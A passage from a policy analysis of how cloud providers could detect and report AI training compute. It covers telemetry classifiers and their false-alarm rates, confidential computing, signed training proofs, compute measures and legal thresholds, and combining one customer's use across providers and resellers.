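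Once a second, their software took nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data entered and left the chip. Taking these readings does not measurably slow the customer's job, and none of them contains the customer's code or data.

The software cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 quantities for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the results of 400 decision trees, then classified each window as coming from a training job or not. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about those quantities.

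The changes over time matter because a single snapshot can be misleading. In a separate experiment on one type of chip, Rahman and Tajdari compared how much calculation each job did for every unit of data it moved to or from memory. Of the 286 non-training configurations they tried, 101 fell within the range typical of training. But training takes about three times as much calculation per token as inference, and a power reading can pick up the energy used by the extra work.

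On runs that it had not learned from, the classifier classified 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the windows that came from training (its recall) and mistook 3.06 per cent of the other windows, or about one in 33, for training (its false-positive rate). When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of the chip models and tested it on ordinary jobs on the ninth, it was more than 99 per cent accurate every time. Accuracy on unfamiliar chips is useful to providers because they keep buying new ones.

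Accuracy falls when customers disguise their work, to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest cases.

The experiments were also tiny compared with the jobs that interest regulators. No run used more than eight accelerators, all in one machine, and the largest model that Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion weights. The runs took about 117 accelerator-hours in total, which is what a cluster of 10,000 accelerators provides in 42 seconds. Larger jobs spread over many machines and depend on a different kind of network. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to remain distinctive at that scale because the machines have to communicate so much. This seems likely, but they have not tested it.

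Rahman and Tajdari also chose and ran every job themselves, so their classifier has never been tested on a real customer's job. A commercial cloud has a much messier mix of customers, and Rahman and Tajdari name some common kinds of work that they left out, such as services that answer many users at once and systems that process large quantities of data.

The classifier also doesn't measure how large a training run is. A student who spends an afternoon adapting a small model on one accelerator and a company that spends three months building a frontier model are both training. If the law requires reports only above a threshold, the provider must also estimate how much computing each job used, which is difficult too.

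### Twenty training jobs among 10,000

A classifier with these error rates could still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags. Suppose that a provider has 10,000 jobs running, of which 20 are training jobs that it ought to report. Assume for the moment that the error rates apply to whole jobs. The classifier would find 98.9 per cent of the 20, which is nearly all of them. It would also flag 3.06 per cent of the other 9,980:

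false alarms = 9,980 × 0.0306 ≈ 305

share of flags that are right = 19.8 ÷ (19.8 + 305) ≈ 6%

The provider would flag about 325 jobs, and about 305 of them would belong to customers who had done nothing reportable. In Rahman and Tajdari's own test, more than 97 per cent of flags were correct. The classifier is the same, but about 62 per cent of the runs in the test were training, compared with 0.2 per cent of the jobs in the example, so a much smaller share of the test's runs could cause a false alarm.

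The classifier gives a probability that a job is training, and the provider can choose how high that probability must be before it flags the job. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators and providers to disagree about where to set it, because a regulator looking for secret training would worry more about missed runs, while a provider would worry more about offending customers.

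Filtering by size works better, and the provider can do it with its billing records. The provider ignores every job that had too little hardware for too short a time, regardless of its power readings, and applies the classifier only to the rest. The table below shows the effect, assuming that all 20 reportable jobs are large enough to remain and that the error rates stay the same.

| Jobs left after filtering by size | Reportable jobs found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
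|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (no filter) | 19.8 | 305 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 19.8 | 30 | 40% |
| 100 | 19.8 | 2.4 | 89% |

With 100 jobs left, the provider can expect two or three false alarms, and its staff could call those customers in a morning. The provider rules out 9,900 jobs using billing records and then about 78 more using the classifier. With so few large customers, a provider might prefer to ask all 100 what they are doing.

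The filter is only this effective while the threshold is high. Lowering the threshold to keep pace with more efficient training would leave more small jobs to classify each time. The jobs left after filtering may also be harder to classify than the average job in Rahman and Tajdari's test, because many would be large chatbot services, which probably look more like training than an idle chip does.

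The assumption about whole jobs also matters, because Rahman and Tajdari measured errors for 30-second windows, and a day-long job contains 2,880 of them. If mistakes occurred at random, about 88 windows in a harmless day-long job would look like training. A provider that flagged a job because of a single window would then flag nearly everybody, while one that required a majority of windows would almost never raise a false alarm. But mistakes are unlikely to be random, because a job that resembles training for 30 seconds will often keep resembling it. The error rate for whole jobs could be well above or below 3 per cent, depending on what customers run and how the provider combines the windows.

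Banks also have to make uncertain judgements. When a customer's payments look like money laundering, the bank files a suspicious-activity report without having seen any crime, and investigators treat the report as a lead. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could ask a customer to explain a job, as banks ask about suspicious transactions. Flags that are right 6 per cent of the time might still be useful for that purpose.

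By contrast, banks report account balances under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), and a tax official in Pretoria can compare a balance reported from Singapore directly with a tax return. A bank may have to guess whether the holder of an old account lives abroad, for example from a foreign phone number, but it knows how much money is in the account.

### Jobs that the provider cannot read

Confidential computing further narrows the provider's view. The text of a prompt normally sits unencrypted in the machine's memory while a model processes it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). Whoever controls the machine could read the text there.

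Confidential computing closes this gap with a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else running on it. The processor encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the provider's software never has. On Nvidia's recent accelerators, the protection also covers the links between the processor and the accelerators in a machine.

Customers need to know that they are dealing with such a machine before they send it anything. In a procedure called attestation, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that can be traced back to the manufacturer. Customers then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they expected.

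Until now, a provider's promise not to look at a customer's code and data has rested largely on its terms of service, which make an exception for legal demands. With confidential computing, the provider could not read the code and data even if a court ordered it to. The provider also loses some of the detailed readings from inside the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that Nvidia turns off detailed profiling of the accelerator in this mode because precise timings could leak information about protected data.

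With this protection in place, the provider still knows who rented the machines and for how long, and it can still measure their electricity use. Asad and Grunseid found that the protection did not increase power draw and sometimes lowered it slightly, because the accelerators spent more time waiting for data. A classifier that relied on power draw could therefore still have a usable signal, although it might need new training examples, since the waiting changes the pattern of power draw. Asad and Grunseid were measuring speed and did not test this.

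Their results also suggest which customers are most likely to adopt the technology. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, and they tested one machine with eight B200 accelerators, running the same jobs with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, the protection slowed inference by only about 1 to 3 per cent, but badly configured software lost 30 to 40 per cent. Training on all eight accelerators typically took 10 to 13 per cent longer, mostly because the machine had to encrypt the data that the accelerators exchanged.

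Training across many machines would be harder to protect. The protected mode blocks the fast route by which accelerators in different machines normally exchange data, so the data has to go through the main processors instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown, but a large training run depends heavily on such exchanges. In mid-2026, then, customers could conceal the contents of inference jobs with little overhead, but a frontier training run, the main target of reporting proposals, was much harder to protect in this way.

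That may change. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* (2026), Nvidia announced a system at the CES trade show with protection covering a whole rack of equipment, and partners were due to offer it from the second half of the year. Each rack contains 72 accelerators, according to Nvidia. A job using 10,000 accelerators would still need about 140 racks, and the data passing between racks would need protection too.

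Cloud companies are already selling services that keep customers' data private from the provider. In June 2026 Google Cloud offered confidential machines with one type of Blackwell chip as a preview, according to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026). It had also made the older Hopper chips generally available in a service that lets several organisations pool their data without revealing it to one another or to Google. In September the Canadian AI company Cohere said that customers of its Model Vault service could keep their data private from both Cohere and the cloud provider. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). The paper adds that recent security incidents show the protection helps only where operators use it properly.

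### Proving what a job was

The same hardware could let a customer prove a single fact about a job to the provider or a regulator without revealing anything else, including its code and data. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer might show that it had tested a model for a particular danger, or that it had not trained on a particular dataset.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a prototype that works this way. Someone sends the protected machine a request that names an operation, such as training or testing a model, and includes a fresh code to stop anyone from passing off an old answer as new. The program in the machine calculates a fingerprint of everything that goes into the operation, which for training means the dataset, the model's design and the training settings. It then carries out the operation and calculates a fingerprint of the result. The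 hardware signs these fingerprints along with one of the program itself, and the accelerator supplies its own attestation.

A regulator that receives the signed record can check that a known program turned a particular dataset into a particular model, without seeing the dataset or the model. But the regulator needs something to compare the fingerprints with, because a fingerprint alone doesn't reveal what is in the dataset.

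Large datasets caused a technical problem. They don't fit in the protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where someone could alter them during the job. The program must therefore take a fingerprint of each record as it reads it. But training software usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary running fingerprint comes out differently if the order changes. Chantasantitam and colleagues solved this by turning each record, together with its position in the dataset, into a large number and multiplying the numbers:

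dataset fingerprint = *h*(record 1, 1) × *h*(record 2, 2) × … × *h*(record *n*, *n*)

Here *h* is the function that produces the numbers, and the multiplication uses arithmetic that keeps the product to a fixed size. The same dataset always gives the same fingerprint, whatever order the numbers are multiplied in. If someone swaps two records on the disk, the fingerprint changes because the records' positions have changed.

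The proofs added less than 11 per cent to the time that common operations took on a machine already in confidential mode, except that preparing a dataset that stayed on disk took about 60 per cent longer. The prototype adapted and tested models with up to 8 billion weights, but the only model it trained from scratch had 124 million weights and used a single H100. The model with 300 billion weights in the earlier example is about 2,400 times as large. Chantasantitam and colleagues also did not try to defend against physical tampering with the hardware, which is a risk if whoever has access to the machine has a reason to cheat.

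If the method works at a larger scale, a customer could use it to clear up a false alarm. A company whose chatbot service looked like training could prove that it was only running a finished model. A developer with a very large bill could show that it had trained several small models rather than one large one, a case Heim and colleagues discuss. The regulator could then rely on proof about the job instead of the provider's guess.

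The customer, however, chooses which jobs to provide proofs for. A developer could supply valid proofs for its harmless experiments and say nothing about the rest of its computing. To notice the omission, someone would have to compare the hours covered by the proofs with the hours on the provider's bill.

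## What quantity a provider would report

Banks all report balances in money, but a cloud provider could report a customer's computing use as the number of chips it set aside, the hours it rented them out, the electricity they used, the amount it charged, or the number of operations they performed. A customer who looks large by one of these measures may look modest by another, and existing laws on AI computing don't agree on which to use.

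The measures also differ in whether they describe a moment or a period. The number of chips a customer holds describes a moment, like a bank balance on 31 December. Hours, electricity, charges and operations add up over a period, like a year's interest, so a law that uses them has to define the period. If a customer rents a cluster for 60 days starting on 2 December, 30 of the days fall in each calendar year, and each annual report would show only half the job. Counting over any 12 consecutive months would fix this, but the provider would have to keep a running total.

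### One rental in five units

Take a customer that rents 20,000 H100s in one data centre for 60 days.

The provider knows the capacity it has assigned to the customer from the first day. To compare customers with different chips, a regulator could use total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in American export controls. TPP multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 1,979 trillion on less precise 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is about 15,800 either way. The measure began as a rating for single chips. For example, a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued in January eases the review of export licences to China for certain chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. The ratings of all 20,000 H100s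 add up to about 316 million TPP.

The provider also counts accelerator-hours, because it bills for them. This rental comes to 20,000 × 60 × 24 = 28.8 million accelerator-hours. But the amount of computation in an hour depends on the chip. The H100's predecessor, the A100, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a customer with 10,000 A100s would use twice as many accelerator-hours as a customer with 5,000 H100s while having only about two-thirds of the computing power.

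Electricity is easy to meter, and the power company can measure it for the whole site without relying on the provider. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips in this rental could use about 20 million kilowatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. A working chip draws far more than an idle one, so electricity use roughly indicates whether the customer used what it rented. But Heim and colleagues caution that power does not rise in step with performance. Newer chips also do more with the same electricity; at full speed, an H100 performs about 1.8 times as many operations per kilowatt-hour as an A100.

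The amount billed comes closest to what a bank reports, and the provider knows it to the cent. This customer would owe $58 million at $2 per accelerator-hour and $86 million at $3. Prices depend on the length of the contract, the customer's bargaining power and the state of the market. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that rents for one of Nvidia's newer chips were dropping in November 2026. A provider that trains its own models may not bill itself for the compute.

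Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, considered a legal threshold based on cost. They cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP cost roughly $7 million. At 40 per cent utilisation, that much training takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour, so the starting figure is open to dispute. They also cite a finding that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing each year. At that rate, $7 million would buy about 2.5 times as many operations after three years, and the legislature would have to keep lowering the threshold to match the same amount of computing.

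Most AI laws measure compute in operations, but no meter in a data centre displays the total. The provider has to estimate it, and for this rental, reasonable methods give estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

| Measure | This rental | Who can measure it | What it indicates about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 20,000 H100s, or about 316 million TPP | The provider, from the first day | How large a job the customer could run at once |
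| Accelerator-hours | 28.8 million | The provider, from billing records | How long the customer could keep it running |
| Electricity | Up to 20 million kWh for the chips | The provider, or the power company for a whole site | Roughly how busy the chips were |
| Amount billed | $58 million at $2 an hour | The provider and the customer | How much money the customer can spend |
| Operations | 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The provider by estimate, the customer more exactly | How capable a model the customer could have trained |

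### Turning hours into operations

Heim and colleagues use the name compute accounting for estimating how much computing a customer or a job has used. They distinguish two kinds.

Theoretical accounting needs only the billing records. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and by the length of the rental, which is 5,184,000 seconds here:

20,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

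That is the most the customer could have done with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the same chips could have performed twice as many operations in the same time. Nvidia also advertises double the speed for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern, but developers seldom train large models that way.

Erben and colleagues recommend counting every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers, because two models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well. A developer can easily follow that rule, but a provider ordinarily doesn't know which number format the customer's software is using, and the software may switch formats during a run. Where different formats share the same chips, Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the shortest, which will tend to overstate the total.

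Real jobs also run well below peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Training a language model typically achieves 20 to 60 per cent of peak speed. The table shows this rental's total for each combination of number format and utilisation.

| Utilisation | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (theoretical peak) | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 60% | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
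| 40% | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 20% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |

Several American laws have used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Three of these eight figures exceed it, one by less than 3 per cent. Whether the provider has to report this customer would therefore depend on which convention it used. The law has to specify the convention, because otherwise a provider that wanted to keep the customer happy would have some room to choose.

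Specialists run into the same problem. In a footnote, Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. At the chip's 16-bit peak speed, that many H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and some 38,000 would be enough to reach 10²⁶. The footnote doesn't state the peak speed used, so a reader can't tell what explains the difference.

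Empirical accounting replaces the assumptions with measurements. Accelerators contain counters that record how many instructions they execute. If the provider can't read these counters, it can use its power and traffic readings to help estimate the number of operations. If the customer left its chips idle for 20 of the 60 days, the measured total would drop by a third, while the theoretical total would stay the same.

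These measurements are harder to get than a bill. Reading the counters may require the manufacturer's software and privileged access to the machine, and Nvidia's confidential mode switches off detailed profiling. The number of records is also a problem. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, some hardware fails about every half hour, according to Erben and colleagues. They would let companies submit averages for a whole training run instead of a log for each chip.

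Heim and colleagues want providers to record each customer's rate of computing as well as its total compute. A customer that splits a model's training between two providers might stay below a limit on total compute at both, but a high rate would still be noticeable.

### The estimate that needs the customer's figures

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by calculating compute from the model, counting six operations for each weight and each token. Erben and colleagues call this the parameter-based method, and the calculation from chips and hours the hardware-based method. The parameter-based result does not depend on which chips the developer used or how long they sat idle, and the developer can calculate it before training starts.

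The formula should count only the weights that are active for each token, which in a mixture-of-experts model are a fraction of the total. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but only 37 billion are active at a time, so using the larger number would overstate the training total by a factor of 18. If the developer freezes some weights and trains the others, the frozen ones take four operations per token instead of six. The formula also leaves out the extra work that very long training texts require, though this is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7 per cent more.

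The provider can't do this calculation, because it knows neither the number of weights nor the number of tokens. Developers often treat both as trade secrets. If a law relied on the parameter-based method, the customer would therefore have to supply the figures, and the provider could only say whether they were plausible.

The two methods agree reasonably well. For 23 models whose developers published enough information to use both, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That is small compared with thresholds that regulators set in multiples of ten, but a tax office would not accept a 40 per cent disagreement between two banks about the same deposit. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both results and that the regulator use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The guidance annexed to their study says to use the harmonic mean, which is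 slightly lower. The choice could determine whether a model exceeds 10²⁶, since estimates of 0.8 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ have a geometric mean of about 1.02 × 10²⁶ and a harmonic mean of about 0.99 × 10²⁶.

Erben and colleagues nevertheless prefer that regulators mainly use the hardware-based method, because it is simple, works for any training technique, and doesn't require developers to reveal how they designed their models. All three advantages favour a cloud provider as the source of the report. The drawback is that nobody can tell from a hardware total how the customer divided up the compute.

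At 40 per cent utilisation, the rental of 20,000 H100s yields 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The customer could have trained a single model using slightly more compute than Llama 3.1 405B, about four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. It could have trained five models using 8.2 × 10²⁴ each, all below the threshold. Or it could have used the chips only to run a finished model of Llama's size for the public, producing about 50 trillion tokens of answers. The provider would report the same figure in all three cases.

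### The thresholds in law

Governments have written three of these quantities into law: total operations, operations per second, and TPP.

| Law | Threshold | What it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Training one model | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations a second | The peak speed of one cluster | Revoked in January 2025 |
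| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Training one general-purpose model | Duties began on 2 August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶ operations | Training one model, including later changes to it | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| US rule on remote access to chips | 12,000,000 TPP | Capacity that data centres provide to companies from certain countries | Took effect on 19 November 2026 |

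New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also uses 10²⁶ operations.

The limits of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ apply to individual models, and the developer has to know when its model has passed them. Under the EU Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a developer would normally know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins. A cloud provider could tell from its own records that a customer had enough computing to pass a limit, but not that any model had passed it.

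Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ because they expected the lower threshold to cover more models than the regulator could examine. The number was hard to predict, and their projections for various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007.

The limit of 10²⁰ operations a second in Executive Order 14110 applied to the cluster itself. Companies had to report the existence and location of any cluster that could exceed that speed and had a fast enough network between its machines. A cluster would have needed about 101,000 H100s to reach the limit with 16-bit numbers but only half as many with 8-bit numbers, so here too, whether a company had to report could depend on the number format.

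TPP avoids this problem because it weights operations by the length of the numbers. The November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is aimed at a level of computing power that customers could use to train or run advanced models. Its threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster, counted at one data centre or across several that are linked closely enough to share work as a single system. In H100s, that is:

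12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 accelerators

A data centre would reach the threshold with about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200 accelerators, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. The 20,000 H100s in the example have a combined TPP of 26 times the threshold.

This limit is strict compared with the others. Running at 40 per cent utilisation for a year, 758 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just short of the EU threshold. At that rate, they would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The old limit for clusters, 10²⁰ operations a second, equals 1.6 billion TPP, or about 133 times the new one. The new limit is lower partly because the rule is also meant to stop companies from running advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them. A limit on capacity also has to account for time, because a customer can keep using a small cluster for as long as it likes.

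Even when providers report capacity, they sometimes need to know what the chips are used for. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers or posts for people on social media. To rely on the exemption, a data centre has to be able to tell that its customer is running such a system and not a chatbot.

### What should count as training

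Thresholds on total operations date from a time when developers spent nearly all of a model's training computing on pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example conversations, a later stage, used only about 1 per cent as much computing as pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason through problems, the developer put about 20 per cent of its computing into later stages. Erben and colleagues say they would not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier.

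Much of the later work is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, software scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which can take much more computing than adjusting the weights. The extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to work out each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so a regulator who counted only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the computing.

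Erben and colleagues therefore propose counting compute that either directly changes the final model's weights or produces training material that depends on the model's state at the time. AlphaGo Zero's practice games count, because their value came from matching the program's current level of play. To save paperwork, developers could leave out the details of minor techniques that together account for less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asked for them.

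The exemption for minor techniques could leave out some that matter despite using little compute. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI improved a model of Llama's size by training it on pairs of better and worse answers. This took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. The model's average test score rose modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues note that such techniques can greatly improve particular abilities, perhaps including dangerous ones.

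Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, is harder to classify. Erben and colleagues would exclude the computing used to generate it, since a developer can reuse the text to train other models. But they acknowledge that the preamble to the EU Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Including it would be awkward in practice. A developer might generate ten answers to a question and keep the best, or generate a hundred and keep one, so the same line of text could take ten times as much computing to produce. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, contains answers from 17 models, and the companies behind many of them haven't disclosed how much computing they used.

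The proposal also excludes abandoned experiments, on the grounds that they add to a company's general knowledge and not to a particular model's weights. California's law expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Whether a model passes a threshold can depend on these choices. The customer with 20,000 H100s, for example, might have used a fifth of its 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training one model, a fifth for reinforcement learning, three-tenths for generating synthetic data, and the remaining three-tenths for experiments it abandoned.

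| What the regulator counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, plus synthetic data | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Everything, as the provider would measure it | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |

Only the first total is below the EU threshold. The provider could report the last one but would struggle to calculate the other three. Producing attempts for reinforcement learning, writing synthetic data and answering the public's questions are all inference, and they probably look similar from outside the machine.

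Any definition also gives developers a reason to move their computing into whatever it leaves out. Suppose a company combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, so the total would be 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. They admit that a developer could use this to hide computing, but had seen no sign of anyone doing so.

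Running a finished model, known as inference, also uses compute. Erben and colleagues leave inference out of a threshold meant for developers, but Heim and colleagues point out that the amount of inference reflects how many copies of a model are running and how fast. Both would matter if the model were dangerous. A provider's figure for capacity or total operations includes inference, which a training threshold leaves out. The provider's figure doesn't separate one kind of computing from another. This is usually a weakness, but it helps here because a developer gains nothing by calling its work something else.

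### A rough figure for deciding whom to question

Supporters of provider reports could accept nearly all of these objections and still want the reports, because a regulator doesn't need to know exactly how much computing each customer used to decide whom to question. Heim and colleagues make roughly this argument. A regulator can tell from a customer's hardware, and how long the customer had it, whether the customer could have trained a model above a given size, and that may be reason enough to look more closely.

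The regulator can allow for its uncertainty by setting the limit low. Suppose it wants to question every customer that could perform 10²⁶ operations in 180 days, which is longer than the two to four months that training a leading model usually takes. If the regulator assumes 8-bit numbers and 60 per cent utilisation, the customer needs about 5,400 H100s, or 86 million TPP. With 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, the customer needs about 16,000 H100s. A limit of 5,400 would catch almost everyone who could perform that many operations in that time, but the regulator would also question some customers that had only a third of the hardware they would probably need.

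Capacity can also be reported earlier, because the provider knows on the first day that it has assigned 20,000 H100s to one customer. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on about the fifteenth day, so a report triggered by the running total would reach the regulator when a quarter of the work was already done. If the threshold were 10²⁶, the work would finish without triggering a report.

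Once the regulator has picked out a customer, it can ask for the numbers that only the customer has. If the customer with 20,000 H100s says it trained the model with 300 billion weights from the earlier example, that accounts for 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is 26 per cent of what the chips could have done with 16-bit numbers, which is within the normal range of utilisation. If it says it trained only a model with 30 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens, that accounts for less than 1 per cent, and the regulator would want to know what the chips did the rest of the time. Erben and colleagues recommend this kind of cross-checking, but warn that it can't reliably detect a company that falsifies its figures carefully. A customer that had trained something larger could say it spent most of the 60 days running a chatbot. To check that claim, the regulator would need the provider's power and traffic readings,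 or a proof from the hardware.

However, the list of customers to question will grow. Between 2018 and 2024, the computing used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year, and companies are also adding chips to serve the public. A fixed threshold of 5,400 H100s would bring in more chatbot services and other ordinary businesses each year. Erben and colleagues discuss tying a threshold to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its size. A regulator could set a capacity threshold the same way, but it would then depend on the leading developers to disclose the size of their runs.

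The provider might do better to report the facts an agency needs to calculate any of these quantities: the type and number of chips, the start and end dates of the rental, and the average utilisation if the provider has measured it. The agency could then apply its own country's convention, as a tax office converts a foreign balance into its own currency, and recalculate if the law changed.

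## Adding up one customer's compute across providers and resellers

A provider's report covers only what the customer rented from that provider. A developer may use three cloud companies at once for ordinary reasons, such as price or a shortage of chips, just as a saver may have accounts at three banks. An agency has to add the reports together to see all of a customer's computing, as tax authorities already do with bank balances.

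### How bank balances are combined

Under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), a bank adds up a customer's accounts only within its own corporate group. The current rule, in the Government Gazette of Mauritius' *Income Tax (Common Reporting Standard) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), requires it to combine all of a person's accounts across the group, but only as far as its computer systems already link them, for example by a client number or taxpayer identification number (TIN). A bank whose savings and investment arms use unconnected systems doesn't have to connect them. The bank counts the whole balance of a joint account towards each holder. If a relationship manager, who looks after particular clients, has reason to know that one person owns or controls several accounts, the bank must also combine those when it decides whether the holder counts as high-value.

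A customer's combined balance determines how thoroughly the bank must check them. According to *Due diligence*, a guidance page from the Australian tax office, a bank treats a customer's old and new accounts as one when it applies the thresholds for these checks. A customer with $600,000 in one account and $500,000 in another would therefore exceed the $1 million threshold for closer checks. The bank still reports each account's balance separately.

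No bank adds its balances to another bank's. If the South African depositor also has an account in Dublin, South Africa's tax authority receives both reports and can match them by her TIN. A report may lack a TIN because some states don't issue one. A bank may also omit it for an older account if it isn't in the bank's records, but the bank must then make reasonable efforts to obtain it. Without a TIN, officials can match the reports by her name, address and date of birth.

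A depositor gains little by spreading her savings across banks, because banks report new individual accounts of any size. If she deposits $10,000 at each of ten banks, the agency gets ten reports and can add them up to $100,000. But if cloud providers report only customers above a compute threshold, someone who rents just under the threshold from each of ten providers generates no reports, so the agency cannot add up her use.

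### What a compute total would need

The agency would first need a way to recognise the same customer in different providers' reports. Companies have tax numbers, and many also have a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code used in finance. But a developer may consist of many companies, each with its own number, so the identifier would have to be traceable to the parent company. A rule like the one for relationship managers could help, since a cloud provider's sales staff may well know that two of their customers belong to the same developer.

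All the reports would also have to reach the same place. Egan and Heim said that their scheme would need providers to work with one another and with the government to limit evasion. An American agency that receives reports only from American providers would miss whatever the customer rents from a Japanese one. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, suggests collecting less detailed figures, with providers disclosing twice a year how much computing they had contracted to each region. The department might notice from these figures that small rentals were growing suspiciously fast in some region, but it couldn't add up any one customer's rentals.

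Most of the legal thresholds apply to the total compute used for a model, which the agency would not have even if it had a complete total for the customer. Suppose a developer rents H100s from three providers in one year, and the agency assumes 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation.

| Provider | Rental | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 H100s for 60 days | 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| B | 5,000 H100s for 40 days | 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
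| C | 3,000 H100s for 70 days | 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Total | 650,000 accelerator-days | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Each rental is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, and the total is more than twice the threshold. If the developer used all three for one model, that model took up to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If it trained a model at A, ran a chatbot at B and tried out designs at C, its largest training run was at most 8.2 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. If it began a model at A and continued training it at C, the run could have reached 1.5 × 10²⁵. And if it only served the public with finished models, it did no training at all. On the agency's assumptions, then:

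0 ≤ largest training run ≤ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At the chips' full 16-bit speed, the upper limit would be 5.6 × 10²⁵. Either figure is a limit only if no rental is missing and the developer has no machines of its own. Both also leave out computing done by others, such as the training of a published model that the developer starts from.

The agency would have to ask the developer how the total divides among models. Signed hardware records of the kind described earlier could help it check the answer if they included a fingerprint of the weights at both the start and the end of each job. If a job at C started with the weights produced at A, the agency could then see that it was a continuation.

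### When the customer is a reseller

Several companies may separate the chips from the person using them. Suppose the owner of a data centre leases a hall to a specialised cloud firm, which fills it with accelerators. The cloud firm rents 5,000 of them to a software company, which sells a service to end users.

| Company | Whom it knows | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre owner | The cloud firm | Electricity used by the whole hall |
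| Specialised cloud firm | The software company | Chips, hours, power and network traffic for each customer |
| Software company | The end users | What each user bought and how much they used |

Whether this matters depends on what the software company sells. If it runs a chatbot, it is the customer a regulator wants to know about, so the cloud firm's report names the right company. If it rents the accelerators out again, the AI developer may be one of its end users. The cloud firm then knows how heavily the chips are being used but not by whom, and the software company, which knows the user, may lack the power and traffic readings.

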